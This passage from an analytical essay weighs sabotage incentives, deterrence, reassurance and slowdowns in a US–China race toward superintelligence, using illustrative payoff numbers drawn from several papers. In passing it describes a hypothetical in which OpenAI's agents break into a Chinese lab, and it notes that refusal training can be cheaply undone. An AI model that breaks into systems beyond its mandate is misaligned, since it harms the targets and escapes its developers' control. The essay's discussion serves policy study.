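Resilience lowers s, the share of the danger that an attack removes. If spare sites and fast recovery cut s from 0.5 to 0.2 in the original example, with p at 40 per cent, the benefit of an attack falls from 20 to 8. That is just below its expected cost of 8.5, so the attack is no longer worthwhile.

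The military part of the strategy gives Washington less reason to carry out the kind of disruption that Stokes wants it to plan for, because a Chinese lead would harm the United States less if it could counter Chinese AI-enabled forces. If L fell from 100 to 40 for the United States, its benefit from sabotaging China would fall from 20 to 8. China could reduce its own incentive to sabotage in the same way. Both countries would be safer if each could tolerate second place than if each were merely hard to sabotage.

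The weakness of resilience is that it looks much like preparation for a race. A rival can't easily tell a spare data centre built in case of attack from one built to train a bigger model, because the same chips can serve either purpose. Defences against AI-enabled weapons might also look like the missile defences that the ABM Treaty restricted, especially if they could stop Chinese nuclear missiles. Frelinger and Mueller don't propose that America seek a monopoly, but China would have only America's assurance that it wasn't seeking one.

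### If only missiles would work

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn more directly about stronger security. They expect governments to protect frontier projects better as the stakes rise. Labs may use large numbers of AIs to find and fix bugs in their own software, and AI-assisted surveillance may make covert sabotage much harder. If hacking and sabotage stopped working, a rival that wanted to stop a project could threaten only missile strikes.

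They imagine a government that wrongly believes its opponent is training its most advanced model in a particular data centre, perhaps because the opponent has started hiding its work. The government considers firing missiles at the building to uphold deterrence, which would risk a nuclear war.

This could happen even if security were imperfect. A rival would face the same choice if it was too weak at hacking to get in, even if other countries could, or if it could get in but couldn't do enough damage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that even in wars involving the leading cyber powers, few cyberattacks have had a very large effect. If they are right, the lower rungs of the escalation ladder were never as useful as Hendrycks and colleagues assume, and removing them changes less than it seems to.

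Removing those options leads a rival to escalate only if it would rather launch missiles than do nothing. In this invented example, covert sabotage has a 40 per cent chance of stopping the leader and an expected harm to the rival of 3 units, while a missile strike has a 60 per cent chance and an expected harm of 50. The table shows the best choice for three governments that value stopping the leader differently, before and after the leader makes covert sabotage impossible.

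| Value of stopping the leader | Covert sabotage possible | Covert sabotage impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | Sabotage (gain of 5) | Nothing |
| 100 | Sabotage (gain of 37) | Missiles (gain of 10) |
| 300 | Missiles (gain of 130) | Missiles (gain of 130) |

Better security stops the government that values success at 20, but it makes the one that values success at 100 switch from sabotage to missiles. With these numbers, the switch happens at values between about 83 and 235. Below that range, security prevents an attack, and above it, the government would have used missiles anyway.

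Some governments have bombed a rival's facilities when sabotage wasn't enough. Israel is widely believed to have blown up the cores for Iraq's Osirak reactor in a French warehouse in 1979, two years before it bombed the reactor. The United States reportedly helped create Stuxnet and later bombed Iran's enrichment plants. But neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons, so the attackers could expect tolerable retaliation. Outside an existing war, no state appears to have bombed a nuclear-armed rival to stop it from developing a technology.

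Between the United States and China, blocking the less escalatory forms of sabotage would usually leave a rival with no option it was willing to use, unless its government thought its survival was at stake. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless activity. They add that either might still accept that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, especially if the other side's AIs were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

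The order in which labs block a rival's options also matters. In an earlier example, the lagging state preferred theft, which gave it a net gain of 14, to sabotage, which gave it 11.5. A lab that stopped theft but not sabotage would remove its rival's preferred option and leave the more damaging one. Most work on lab security has focused on theft.

A rival that learns a lab will be secure against sabotage in six months also has a reason to sabotage it before then. The same logic underlies preventive attacks on a country whose army is growing. The leading country would probably cause less alarm by strengthening its labs' security early and gradually than by rushing to do so when superintelligence seemed near.

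Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a race would also raise the risk of nuclear war, and they can't say whether a race or deterrence is worse, so they don't conclude that states should give up on deterrence. Like Barnett and Scher, they expect deterrence to weaken once developers no longer need huge data centres.

### The bid for a lead

Katzke and Futerman would blame the race itself. They grant the main assumption of people who want America to race, that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, but argue that this would make the race self-defeating. If rivals can steal the research, they will keep pace and the leader will gain little, but if they can't, they may attack. Very tight security also tends to concentrate the project in one place, where a single strike could destroy it, and may deter some of the best researchers.

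They see three ways a state might race without a serious risk of war. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing and the state wouldn't need to beat them. It might hide the project, but something so large is unlikely to stay hidden. Or its rivals might think they had a good chance of winning. That would require a very close race, in which the leader had no time to spare for safety.

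They cite a war game about such a race, in which the runners-up regularly attacked the leader, as evidence that second place is dangerous. The war game has the same limits as the RAND games.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustrative numbers, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a country thinks there is a chance q that the other will hold back, restraint is worth 10q and racing is worth 1 + q. Restraint is better whenever q is above about 11 per cent, so even inspections that are far from perfect could be enough.

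This encouraging result depends heavily on assigning a low value to racing alone. If a government valued racing alone at 9, it would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that its rival was holding back to hold back itself. If the value were above 10, the game would become a Prisoner's Dilemma and no amount of trust would be enough.

In one example, a cautious government still chooses to race. It thinks it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build one if it doesn't. It considers both outcomes equally terrible, so it builds. An agreement would change its mind only if it reduced the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

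Inspections might do that, but Katzke and Futerman, drawing on arms control research, warn that an inspector who sees enough to confirm that a country is complying may also see enough to help attack it. They think superintelligence projects would be easier to inspect than most AI, because the projects would need enormous data centres and wouldn't yet be part of the wider economy. They suggest keeping the computers that train such systems apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors learn little about the armed forces. Separation would also let an attacker hit the training site without appearing to blind the other side's commanders.

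Rendall and colleagues question whether a race has begun. They see little public sign that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they blame much of the talk of a race on American sources, including technology companies with an interest in looser regulation. US decisions to let China buy some advanced chips suggest to them that the US isn't consistently racing either. The danger is that China will believe there is a race and start racing. Two of the three also wrote *Against racing to AGI*, so the two papers don't support this view independently.

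Their most practical suggestion is to share research on keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Similarly, no country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. Shared research would reduce the fear of losing control, which better data-centre security does not address. It could also speed up the rival's work, since a model that does what its developers intend is more useful as well as safer.

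### Promising not to use the advantage

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States, if it is going to take the lead in AI anyway, could convince other countries that it would not "trample" them, meaning use AI to threaten their survival. Mazarr's proposed promise not to attack AI projects would instead restrain both the leader and the state that is behind.

They give two reasons why such a promise is hard to believe. First, the United States would make the promise while other countries could still hurt it, but would have to keep its word once they no longer could. Second, the people in charge may be replaced, or may change their minds once they have so much power. Both are versions of Fearon's commitment problem.

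Expensive gestures are a poor way for a country leading in AI to prove its good intentions, although strategists often say they work. A government that planned to dominate the world would gladly spend a large sum to avoid being attacked before it was ready, so the spending wouldn't distinguish it from a peaceful one. Breaking a public promise would at least damage a government's reputation later, but a country that ruled the world might not care.

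Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make domination harder. Congress could demand more say over first strikes and covert operations. The Pentagon could allow more oversight of secret weapons programmes that use AI. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. None of these would be enough alone, and some could backfire, because a rival might take new rules for AI-designed weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

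Patell and Guest's more speculative ideas include weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and a form of escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable as security for a promise. For example, the United States might keep many of its AI chips in a country it didn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked another state, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such limits today, and they find it far from obvious that it should. A country with powerful AI might also be able to take the chips back by force, or be so rich by then that it didn't need them.

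To rely on technical guarantees, foreign governments would also have to confirm that a known model would refuse to help with domination and that no secret model existed. Anyone with the weights can cheaply undo some of the training that makes a model refuse requests. Even a model that always refused to attack could help with research that led to a new weapon, or help build a successor that didn't refuse.

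But a rival doesn't need complete reassurance. Let u be the rival's estimate of the chance that the United States would use a decisive advantage against it. With the original numbers and p at 40 per cent, the benefit of sabotage is 20 × u, which is less than the cost of 8.5 if u is below about 43 per cent. If the rival is 90 per cent sure that the United States will gain the advantage, u has to be below about 19 per cent. Reassurance is therefore easier while other countries still doubt that a decisive advantage is possible. It also has to last only until they catch up or find another source of strength.

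Any assurance to Beijing would have to cover companies as well as the government. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private lab, as an extension of American state power. Beijing may not be reassured by a presidential promise if it thinks the labs could act for the state, or by a lab's promise if it thinks the state could take over the lab.

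### Talks and slowdowns

Diplomatic assurances are weak evidence of what a state will do, because a state can easily give them without intending to keep them. Patell and Guest still think regular talks are useful, because the leader can learn whether its rival believes the leader's promises and whether it is considering an attack, and the two can negotiate stronger commitments.

In September 2026 the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue with China on what Washington calls "super intelligence", according to Axios. Trump's remark about "joint guardrails" followed his exchange with Xi in November. But there is no public sign that the two governments have discussed sabotage of each other's AI projects.

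An incident channel would be most useful after an accident. If OpenAI's agents broke into a Chinese lab, as in the case imagined earlier, American officials could use the channel to explain what had happened and offer the company's logs, once they knew the facts. The channel would help less with deliberate sabotage, because a government that had ordered an attack could use it to deny responsibility. MAIM would require a more awkward conversation, in which each side told the other which projects it was prepared to attack.

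If the leading labs slowed down, a lagging power would gain some of the delay it might otherwise seek through sabotage, without risking retaliation. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks after the July incidents, but the pause was too short and too narrow to have much of this effect, and its competitors could carry on.

Even a long pause by one lab may change little. In the earlier example of a country with three labs, a six-month pause by the leading lab would delay the country by only two months. The pause would also reassure a rival only if the rival believed that the work had stopped. If it suspected that the lab was still training in secret, the pause might alarm it more than a public release would.

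If all the leading labs slowed down and let outsiders verify it, the incentive for sabotage would probably shrink, though not at every stage. In the earlier table, a modest attack was worthwhile for a state four months behind but not for one twelve months behind. A slowdown that narrowed the gap from twelve months to four could therefore increase the temptation if nothing else changed. But a visible slowdown should also reduce the rival's fear that the leader will gain a decisive advantage. With a four-month gap, the attack is no longer worthwhile once p falls from 30 per cent to below about 14 per cent.

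Aschenbrenner also wanted the leader to be able to give up part of its lead to work on safety, but only during the intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume China would let the United States get that far. Giving up some of the lead earlier, where China could see it, would narrow the gap and make a loss of control less likely. China might respond by slowing down too, or it might use the extra months to overtake the United States. A leader that feared being overtaken would want inspections in place before it slowed down.
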